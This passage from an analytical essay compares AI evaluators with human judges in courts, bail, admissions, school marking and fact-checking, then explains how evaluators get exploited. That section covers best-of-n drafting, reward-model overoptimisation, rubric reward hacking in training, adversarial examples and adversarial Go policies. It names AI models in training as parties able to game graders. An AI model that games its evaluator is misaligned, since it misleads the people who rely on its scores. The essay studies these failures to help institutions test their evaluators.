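This defence suits the war crimes case better than the car accident. If judges were departing from the law out of fairness, they should have done so more often where the doctrine is loose or where one party has the better moral claim. In the second experiment the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, and neither did GPT-5. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, though a sample of 61 could easily miss a real one. Some of the departures were probably mistakes, since Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

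An institution can use a noise audit to separate discretion from error. If its judges depart from the rule in the same cases and for similar reasons, the rule probably leaves out something important, and the reference verdict should allow for it. If the judges depart from it in different cases, the departures are more likely to be noise.

Posner thinks the models are formalist because they learn from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of the law and leave out much of what moved the judge. He asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, since students apply the law in the same rigid way. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. If he is right, those reasons are less useful for checking a verdict.

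But language models can look beyond the wording of a rule. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but respects its purpose, and a customer with a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four language models rated how far they agreed that customers like these had broken the rule. Both text and purpose affected the ratings of the people and of every model. The same was true for new examples that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models cannot simply have memorised published answers.

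The people in this experiment were not judges, and the examples state each rule's purpose outright, which statutes often don't. The result still suggests that GPT-4o can weigh some things besides the text, even though it is indifferent to a defendant's character. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. The standard deviation was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 1.16 for the human participants. Less variation is desirable if the human spread is noise, but not if it reflects reasonable disagreement.

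Researchers at Duke University also tested how well chatbots judge what a "reasonable person" would do, a standard that courts apply to contracts, accidents and landlord disputes. The chatbots came close to human judgments in some areas but showed worrying trends, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026).

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran recommend AI that supports judges without replacing them and respects the value of human judgment. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a trial with 1,559 judges that tested this kind of support rather than comparing judges with a machine.

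### An automatic grader in a Polish exam

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested a language model at marking whole judgments. This is harder than choosing between two states' laws, which requires a single short answer, because the marker must read a long argument, check its citations and decide whether its conclusion follows.

In one study, three models took the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and have two hours to write a judgment. To pass, they must score at least 50 points out of 100 and make no fundamental errors. The models had the same time limit as the human candidates, and the official examining committee marked their work. GPT-4o then marked the same three judgments, using criteria from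 the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o scored each of them far above the pass mark, and on average 63 points higher than the committee did. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between them in quality. It scored GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, only three points apart, whereas the committee scored them 29 points apart.

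Most of the gap came from the marks for use of the law. The committee gave all three judgments 0 out of 30 because the models had cited provisions that did not exist, misapplied real ones or repeated those in the question without analysing them. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28. For style and language, GPT-4o gave all three 8 out of 10, close to the committee's 7 for the two better judgments. The committee admitted that the judgments had looked legally sound at first glance, so GPT-4o's marks resemble an expert's first impression before checking the citations.

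The study covers only three judgments, all failing, so it cannot show how GPT-4o would mark a good judgment or one written by a human candidate. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The committee's remarks also suggest that it knew language models had written the texts, which may have made it stricter. Examiners disagree among themselves too, but they are very unlikely to differ by 63 points.

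The result is compatible with GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident, because an evaluator can apply a stated doctrine correctly to a short set of facts and still fail to detect that a polished judgment relies on a nonexistent article of law. Anyone who wants to use an evaluator on long documents should test it on such documents, including some that are well written but wrong.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

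Bail appears to offer a firmer reference verdict than an examiner's marks, because a released defendant either returns to court or does not. Jon Kleinberg and others published the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in 2018, and Fryer cited it for his proposal. They trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to return. In their simulation, following its predictions would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, since New York law required judges to consider only flight risk.

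However, researchers cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, a problem that Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair* calls selective labelling. One way round it is to compare lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss theirs. The algorithm then ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and marks the ten riskiest for jail. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who missed their court date, 80 released defendants remain, of whom 11 missed theirs. The algorithm has then released as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer missed court dates. Researchers know what all 90 defendants did, so they do not have to guess any outcomes.

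The method needs judges who receive similar defendants. If the lenient judge handles mostly minor charges, her defendants would do better under any system. The method also cannot support a proposal to release more people than the most lenient judge does, because the outcomes for her ten jailed defendants are missing.

The comparison is also limited because judges know things that the algorithm doesn't. The Stanford researcher Jure Leskovec gives the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court to show support. The records don't mention the family, but the lenient judge may have considered their presence when deciding whom to release. The algorithm then starts with a group that the lenient judge has already screened. The comparison therefore tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, and an algorithm working alone might do worse.

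The estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% require more assumptions than the comparison with lenient judges. To reduce failures without jailing more people, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those defendants would have done if released. The study found that judges released many high-risk defendants and jailed many lower-risk ones, so there was probably room for improvement, though its size is less certain. A simulation on old cases also cannot show how judges would respond to an algorithm's advice.

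### Admissions files

Universities have the same gap in their records for rejected applicants. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness And Performance In Harmony*, measured whether similar applicants received the same decision, a measure that does not depend on later outcomes.

They used 870 applicant profiles from a single year, with grades, essays and leadership experience, and trained several models to predict the university's decisions. For each applicant, they found the five with the most similar profiles and compared the applicant's decision with the average decision for those five. The consistency score is

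C = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |y_i − ȳ_i|,

where N is the number of applicants, y_i is 1 if applicant i received an offer and 0 otherwise, and ȳ_i is the share of the five similar applicants who received one. If an applicant gets an offer and three of the five do too, the gap is 0.4. A score of 1 means that similar applicants always received the same decision.

The university's offers scored 0.60. A model built from decision trees scored 0.75 and a neural network 0.78. At the earlier stage, when staff recommend applicants for admission, the staff recommendations scored 0.56, the decision trees 0.75 and the neural network 0.81.

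The measure favours the models, so these results may make the people look worse than they were. Liu and colleagues judged how similar files were by comparing numerical summaries of them, produced with a language model called BERT. The classifiers used the same kind of summary as their input, so they would tend to treat files with similar summaries alike. An admissions officer may have treated two essays differently because of a real difference that the summaries missed, and the measure would count this as inconsistency.

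The score also depends on how many applicants receive offers. If a university made offers by lottery to a share q of applicants, the expected score would be 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 if half the applicants get offers and 0.82 if a tenth do. An evaluator could look more consistent than the staff just by rejecting more people, so a fair comparison would have both make the same number of offers.

The neural network and the university's staff were almost equally accurate. The network matched the university's final offer for 82.8% of applicants, and the staff's recommendations matched it for 80.9%. The network's figure corresponds to 72 of 87 test files, so its lead amounts to fewer than two applicants. The staff's figure doesn't correspond to any whole number of 87 files, so Liu and colleagues evidently scored people and models on different sets. As with the Zucker School's model, accuracy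 was measured against the institution's own decisions.

Liu and colleagues also deleted gendered words such as "she" and "son" from the files. This reduced the share of profiles to which another model could confidently assign a sex from about 90% to about 19%. The counts behind these percentages add up to 1,121 profiles, but the study had only 870, so the percentages should be treated with some caution. Prediction accuracy did not fall after the deletion, which is evidence that an evaluator can predict as accurately without obvious clues to an applicant's sex. The result does not show that deserving men and women run the same risk of rejection, because that would require the error rates for each sex.

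### Pupils' stories and the order of the pages

Schools can test consistency more directly because an essay doesn't change between markings. No More Marking, a company that runs assessments for schools, has published its own data on whether a verdict changes when two scripts swap places.

The company uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Many such choices together produce a ranking, much as a reward model's scores do. The company asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to make 398 comparisons between 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Teachers had already judged the same pairs. When the company reversed the order of the stories in each pair, 23% of the model's decisions changed, and the model tended to choose the second story. The company attributes the changes to the order because it had set the model to produce its most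 likely output each time.

Human judges showed hardly any such preference. In more than 37 million decisions in the company's database, they chose the script on the left 51% of the time.

However, the 23% is how often the model changed its decision when the stories were swapped, while the 51% is how often teachers chose the script in one position. If every changed decision had favoured the second story, the model would have chosen the second story in 61.5% of all its comparisons. Its preference for one position was therefore at most 11.5 points from an even split, compared with one point for the teachers. That is still a large difference, but the 51% doesn't show how consistent the teachers were. If they changed their minds on a second reading, but switched to the left script as often as to the right, the figure would stay the same. To find out whether teachers are more consistent than the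 model, the company would have to show them the same pairs again in the opposite order.

The obvious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. In this test, the 77% of the model's choices that stayed the same would stand, and a teacher could decide the other 23%. No More Marking is sceptical of the usual remedies, which include reversing the order and allowing ties, and a stable choice may still be a bad one. But running both orders shows which choices depend on the order, and it costs much less than a second teacher. An institution that compares applicants in pairs should do the same, so that no applicant loses a place for appearing first.

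The company has a commercial interest in human comparative judgement, though it also sells AI features to schools. Its test covers one model, one age group and one kind of writing. The test requires only old scripts and two runs, so a school can easily repeat it on any model it is about to buy.

### Checking factual claims

An evaluator should be better at judging factual claims than stories, because a search can often show whether a claim is true. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, compared an automated fact-checker with human annotators. The checker uses a language model to split a long answer into claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone. It then searches the web and decides whether the results support each claim.

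On about 16,000 claims, the checker agreed with the annotators 72% of the time. The researchers investigated 100 of the disagreements afresh and found the checker right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

The sample of disagreements indicates which side was more accurate, which the 72% agreement rate alone could not do. The two differed on 28% of claims, so the checker was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all claims, while the reverse was true for at most 7%. The checker was therefore roughly 15 points more accurate. Because the researchers examined only 100 disagreements, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 19 points. The calculation leaves out claims that both got wrong in the same way, so it gives the difference between their error rates but not the rates themselves.

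The annotators were also at a disadvantage because they worked from Wikipedia, while the checker and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the whole web. A claim that was true but missing from Wikipedia would count against the annotators even if they had read the article perfectly. They were paid crowd workers, and a professional fact-checker with a search engine would be harder to beat.

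More recent evidence comes from narrower fields. Besides the written exam, Karp and colleagues tested whether models could extract procedural facts from 101 Polish appeals, such as the filing date and whether the appellant had paid the fee. A researcher had checked the correct answers against the source documents. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions and 98.1% on the others. Some questions, however, could usually be answered correctly without reading the appeal. For example, only 4% of the appeals were late, so an evaluator that called every appeal punctual would be right 96% of the time. GPT-4.1's lowest accuracy was 95%, on whether a case should end without a full judgment, for instance because the appellant had withdrawn the claims.

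The examining committee gave the same model no points for applying the law to the facts. An average over all factual claims can hide this difference. An institution should therefore measure separately how well the evaluator finds facts in a record, notices missing records and decides what follows from what it finds.

### How to run the comparison

People and the evaluator should judge the same files and see the same information. If readers see interview notes and the evaluator doesn't, the test measures the value of the interview as well as the quality of the judgment. If the institution wants its people to use that extra information, as a judge may when a family comes to court, it should run a second test in which each side works as it would in practice. The difference between the two results shows how much the extra information is worth.

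The experts who supply the reference verdict should not know what the readers or the evaluator decided. In the study by Salinas (2026), law instructors compared pairs of answers to students' questions without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written each one. The researchers also kept both sets of answers free of references to particular lectures, which might have revealed the author. The instructors preferred the AI answers 75% of the time, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). The experiment tested answers, so it does not show that a model could mark them, but institutions can use its design.

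A comparison needs fewer blind expert verdicts if experts concentrate on the files where the readers and the evaluator disagree, because only those files can show which is more accurate. Suppose the readers and the evaluator judge 400 files and disagree on 60. Experts then examine those 60 and agree with the evaluator on 38 and the readers on 22. The evaluator is ahead by 16 files, or four percentage points. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The experts should also judge a random sample of the other 340 files, mixed in with the disputed ones, so that the institution can learn how often the readers and the evaluator make the same mistake.

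Agreement between people can be used as a benchmark only if two readers judge at least some of the files independently. Virginia Tech, where a model replaced one of two readers, can use this benchmark if it has kept the old scores. It can compare how often two readers differed by more than two points with how often a reader and the model do now. A rise would suggest that the model judges essays differently from people. Experts who don't know which score came from the model could then examine a sample of the disputed essays to see which score was right.

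The institution should also break the results down by group, giving false positive and false negative rates for both the readers and the evaluator. An evaluator can make fewer mistakes than the readers overall but more about one group. A sample large enough to compare overall accuracy is usually too small to detect this. If a group supplies 60 of the 400 files, the readers and the evaluator will differ on only about nine of them, and a six-to-three split would be very weak evidence that either is more accurate for that group. The institution should draw extra files from its smaller groups, then weight the results so that the overall average still reflects its real applicants.

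## Why an accurate evaluator can still be exploited

An evaluator's average error depends on how many mistakes it makes across the files it happens to receive, but someone with a stake in a decision needs only one mistake in their favor, on one file. A low error rate makes that mistake harder to find, but by less than one might expect.

### Trying again until a draft passes

Over-acceptance means accepting a submission, or a single criterion in it, that fails according to the reference verdict. The evaluator at the invented university over-accepts 4% of weak files. Suppose an applicant with a weak file produces many drafts, runs each one through the evaluator or a close copy of it, and submits the one with the highest score. If every draft has an independent 4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is

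1 − 0.96^n.

The chance is 50% with 17 drafts and 61% with 23. The evaluator is as accurate as before, and the winning draft may be no better than the other 22. Writing 23 versions of an essay used to take weeks, but a language model can do it in minutes.

The 61% figure assumes that the drafts' results are independent, which they rarely are. Drafts from one applicant share the same grades, school and life story, and the evaluator may reject all of them for the same reason. Suppose each draft has a 40% chance of passing for a tenth of weak applicants and no chance for the rest. A single draft still has a 4% chance on average, but trying 23 drafts works for only about 10% of weak applicants. If the evaluator's mistakes depended only on things that redrafting can't change, 23 drafts would be no more likely to succeed than one.

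An applicant who studies an evaluator's scores can do better than chance by changing whatever seems to affect them. This requires feedback. A model in training gets it on every answer, but an applicant who submits once a year does not, unless they can practise on a similar model.

### How much gaming cancels the advantage

The university preferred the evaluator because it over-accepted 4% of weak files, while human readers over-accepted 10%. Let *h* be the human rate, *m* the evaluator's ordinary rate, and *a* the success rate of weak applicants who game the evaluator. If a share *s* of weak applicants do so, the evaluator over-accepts (1 − s)m + sa of all weak files. This equals the human rate when

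s = (h − m) / (a − m).

With h = 0.10, m = 0.04 and a = 0.6, the evaluator loses its advantage over human readers once 10.7% of weak applicants game it. At that rate, about 857 of the 8,000 weak applicants would game it, and 514 of them would get in. Another 286 would get in through ordinary error, for a total of 800, the same number that the human readers let through.

Making the evaluator more accurate on ordinary files does little to change this. If *m* fell from 0.04 to 0.01, the break-even share would rise only to 15.3%, whereas halving the success rate of gaming to 0.3 would raise it to 23.1%.

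The sum so far is unfair to the evaluator, because it assumes that nobody can game human readers. Let *b* be the rate at which readers accept weak files that applicants have shaped to win. If the same share of applicants shape their files either way, the break-even point becomes

s = (h − m) / ((a − m) − (b − h)).

If *b* = 0.3, the evaluator outperforms the readers until 16.7% of weak applicants submit shaped files. If shaped files fool the readers as often as they fool the evaluator, it outperforms them until every weak applicant submits one. The institution's choice can therefore depend on *a* and *b*, which a test on honest files does not measure.

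### Overoptimisation

Picking the highest-scoring of 23 drafts tends to give a better draft, because an evaluator's score usually tracks quality to some extent. The danger is overoptimisation, where a learned score is pushed so far that it keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then selected answers by a smaller model's score and checked what the gold model thought of them. For the best of *n* answers, the gold score followed the formula

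R = d(α − βd).

R is the average gain in quality over an unselected answer, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly further selection works against it. The amount of selection is *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the selected answers differ from those the system ordinarily gives. For the best of *n* answers,

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and is back where it started at d = α/β = 4:

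| Answers to choose from | d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 | 1.48 | 0.93 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first couple of dozen answers. Beyond about 147, choosing from more answers makes the selected answer worse on average, even though its score keeps rising. The last row is an extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested at most 60,000 answers. They chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on larger numbers, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve afterwards.

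Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and random error, the top-scoring answer usually has both high quality and an error in its favor. When quality and error vary by the same amount, on average half of any extra score reflects higher quality. This noise slows the improvement but does not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

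Larger reward models and more training comparisons made the decline less severe, but the benefit of more data grows slowly, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The paper proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this square root by only 41%. The paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The amount of optimisation an evaluator can safely withstand also grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

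Both studies used an artificial gold judge. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately, and that the formula may fail for models that can. Applicants can, so the curve may be too optimistic for them as well.

Evaluators with written rubrics show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run on medical questions in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score being optimized climbed to 72%. Someone watching only the optimized score would have thought the model was still improving.

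A rubric can also cause problems when the evaluator applies it correctly, because no list of criteria covers everything that makes an answer good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on a medical rubric. Leading language models using the rubric preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same kind of judges preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the coverage of clinical answers by five points but cut their appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half the original level. Language models made all of these judgments, so the results are weaker evidence than a panel of doctors would provide. But an institution that checks only whether an evaluator applies its rubric accurately would miss this kind of failure.

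### Mistakes close to almost every input

Selection and overoptimisation rely on many attempts. An interested party who searches methodically may also find that a small change to an input is enough to cause a mistake. Image classifiers with excellent average accuracy are prone to such deliberately altered inputs, which are called adversarial examples.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*), looked for a geometric reason why accurate classifiers can still be fooled. They trained a neural network to identify which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, using spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found mistakes on the inner sphere, at an average distance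 of only 0.18 from a randomly chosen point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. The point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates.

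Now suppose a classifier is wrong about 4% of the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps these mistakes as far as possible from the other points is a cap around the north pole. To cover 4% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.078, which is very near the equator. A typical point is then only about 0.08 from a mistake, and any other arrangement brings the mistakes closer. In general, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

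Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n,

where *n* is now the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of cases into standard deviations on a bell curve. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 4% to 0.4%, increases the distance by only about half, to 0.12. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) makes a similar argument for any set of points on a sphere that is not too small, whatever its shape.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that made none. When they trained the same network on less data, its estimated error rate was still below one in ten billion, even though most of its 500 key parameters were outside the correct range, because the wrong parameters cancelled each other out on ordinary points. When the researchers started from a perfect set of parameters and continued training, the average result improved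 but new mistakes appeared. Training for average accuracy can therefore make a classifier easier to exploit.

It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real data. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier with a 1% error rate could in principle have its mistakes 6.59 away on average. A network they trained had a 0.7% error rate, but its mistakes were only 1.3 away. The geometry did not require them to be so close, so there is room for improvement. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs, which show that adversarial examples are unavoidable under some assumptions about how the data are spread out, but not when each class occupies a small enough region. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning rather than a proof that image classifiers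 cannot be made robust, which seems right.

An application essay resembles a point on a sphere even less than a picture does, but a long file contains many details that an applicant can change without affecting its merits. A low error rate on ordinary files is therefore poor evidence that an applicant would find it hard to make changes that cause the evaluator to err.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

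The board game Go is a good test of whether very capable systems still have such weaknesses, because the best programs play far better than any person and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although they lost to human amateurs. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents also beat other superhuman programs they had never played.

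KataGo's developer retrained the program, which then defended well against the original opponent. However, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new opponents that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version and 56% against a stronger version from May 2024. They also trained their own defender over nine rounds in which it and an attacker took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it. Using a different type of neural network did not solve the problem either.

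Retraining helped somewhat, especially when the program had more time to search before each move. The latest network in the study dates from May 2024, so programs trained since then may be harder to exploit. The attackers could consult the program as often as they liked, which few applicants can do, but a company with its own copy of an evaluator could.

### When applicants respond to the pass mark

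Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend time, money or effort changing their features to get a better result. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

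"Strategic Classification" describes the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who then decides whether to change their features. The Contestant changes them only if acceptance is worth the effort or expense. The Jury knows this and chooses the classifier that will be most accurate after the Contestant responds. It should therefore give little weight to features that are easy to fake, however well they predicted success in the past.

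In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could change their features in response to it. Guessing would have scored 50%. A classifier built on a correct model of those responses scored about 80%. The simulation specified exactly how hard each change was to make, and an institution will seldom have such precise information.

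Other things matter besides accuracy. Suppose a university wants to admit every applicant whose honest score is at least 70. Coaching can raise a score without making the applicant any more deserving. To get a place, most applicants would pay to raise their score by up to ten points. Poorer applicants would pay for only up to five, because each point costs them twice as much relative to what they can afford. The table shows what happens at different published pass marks. The last column assumes that deserving applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 70 to 99.

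| Pass mark | Undeserving but accepted | Deserving but shut out | Average rise the deserving need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Most applicants at 60–69, poorer ones at 65–69 | None | 0 points |
| 75 | Most applicants at 65–69 | None | 0.5 points |
| 78 | Most applicants at 68–69 | Poorer applicants at 70–72 | 1.2 points |
| 80 | None | Poorer applicants at 70–74 | 1.8 points |

At a pass mark of 80, most applicants get the right result. An applicant with an honest score of 69 would need to buy 11 points and gives up, while one with a 70 buys ten and gets in. But the applicant with a 70 already deserved a place and now has to pay for it. Poorer applicants with honest scores of 70 to 74 also deserve places, but they cannot afford the six to ten points they need.

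In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average effort or expense that deserving people would need to be accepted. They proved that this burden always rises when an institution makes its classifier more accurate by preparing for gaming, assuming that looking more deserving always takes more effort or expense. They point to credit scoring, where even people who can easily repay a loan open extra credit lines to improve their scores. They recommend that institutions consider a pass mark between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate once people game it. In the example, a mark of 75 would still admit some undeserving applicants but would exclude no deserving ones.

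*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models groups that differ in how hard it is for them to manipulate their results. In the model, the institution's best published rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some members of the disadvantaged group, as in the example at a pass mark of 78. Both errors remain even if the institution knows how hard manipulation is for each group, as long as it must use the same rule for everybody.

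Hu and colleagues found that subsidising coaching for poorer applicants can leave both richer and poorer applicants worse off. Suppose the university starts with a pass mark of 75, then subsidises coaching until poorer applicants can also raise their scores by ten points. It can now raise the pass mark to 80 and make no mistakes. Only the university gains, because nobody who was previously rejected gets in, and deserving applicants in both groups generally have to give up more for the same place unless they were already at 80 or above.

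The results would be less bleak if coaching also taught applicants something useful. These models assume that raising a score doesn't change an applicant's merit, which is true of buying books without reading them but only partly true of studying for an exam. If a university rewards things worth learning, some of the effort applicants put into raising their scores also educates them.

### Publishing or hiding the criteria

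Keeping the university's pass mark and criteria secret is not a lasting solution, according to Hardt and colleagues, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from who gets accepted. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people still try to improve their chances when the institution withholds its classifier.

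Secrecy can also make the competition less fair, because families who can pay an experienced consultant will guess the criteria better than those who cannot. Secrecy also denies applicants the reasons that procedural fairness calls for.

Institutions can also disclose part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) models an institution that chooses how vague to be, within limits set by a regulator, and examines when openness would serve the institution's own interests. A university could, for instance, publish what it values and how applicants can show it, but not the exact weight of each measure. This makes most sense when the published criteria are hard to fake. The university would do better to drop a criterion that works only in secret than to keep it hidden.

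### How human readers differ

People can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In the running example, a human reader is more likely than the evaluator to wrongly accept a draft on any one reading. If an applicant could show 23 drafts to readers who each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly accepting one, at least one draft would pass 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the evaluator.

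But applicants do not get 23 readings from human readers. At Virginia Tech's rate of two minutes each, that many readings would take 46 minutes of staff time, and a reader would probably become suspicious well before the last draft. A program can score thousands of drafts without anyone noticing, unless the institution limits or monitors its use. Human readers are therefore much harder to practise on, even if they make more mistakes.

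Human readers also disagree with one another. An applicant does not know whether the file will go to a reader who loves stories about hardship or one who is tired of them, and so cannot write for a single taste. This inconsistency makes human decisions harder to exploit, but it also makes them unfair to honest applicants. A learned evaluator removes the inconsistency and gives every applicant the same target.

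The risk grows when many institutions use the same evaluator, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service. Suppose five universities each reject 10% of deserving applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject one deserving applicant in 100,000, but if they use the same evaluator in the same way, all five will reject the same one in ten. Gaming the evaluator also becomes more rewarding, because an applicant who finds a weakness can exploit it at all five universities.

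Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an evaluator can lower the average quality of decisions even without gaming. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere, and find the remaining objections too weak to count decisively against it. The provider of a shared evaluator can test it more than five universities could separately, and can fix a weakness for all of them with a single repair. But the weakness affects all of them until someone notices it.

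Buying from different suppliers is only a partial remedy. Many equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes, so variety need not reduce accuracy. However, language models share some mistakes, which limits the benefit, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten AI judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared mistakes even between two different kinds of AI judge.

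Human readers can share flaws too. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that hiring managers with the same social biases will wrongly reject similar people, even if they work for different companies. Giving readers the same training and checklist would make them more alike, which would make it easier to tailor a file to them. If they all ask the same language model for a summary before deciding, a file that misleads the model may mislead them too.

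## Measuring how far interested parties can sway the evaluator

To find out how often shaped files fool an evaluator or a human reader, a tester has to shape files as an interested party would.

### Who has a stake

| Interested party | What they can change | Attempts | Who pays for a wrong verdict in their favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Essays and descriptions of activities, but not grades | One a year at each university, plus practice on similar models | A more deserving applicant, who loses the place |
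| Litigant | The advocate, the arguments and their emphasis | One hearing and perhaps an appeal, plus rehearsals | The opponent, who may lose money, a home or their liberty |
| Audited institution | Which records it keeps and how it words them | One per audit, with time to learn from the last | The people its bad decisions go on harming |
| AI model in training | Every word of its answer | Thousands or millions, each with a score | Everyone who later relies on the model |

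An AI model in training has by far the most chances to find a rare mistake by the evaluator. Litigants get few real attempts, but a lawyer who knows which language model a tribunal uses can test fifty versions of a submission on it beforehand.

Litigants are also the only parties in the table who face an opponent with a reason to expose a misleading claim. An applicant's rivals never see the file, and the people an institution has treated badly may not know an audit is taking place.

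### Holding the merits fixed

The basic test keeps the merits of a case the same, changes who argues it or how they present it, and counts the verdicts that change.

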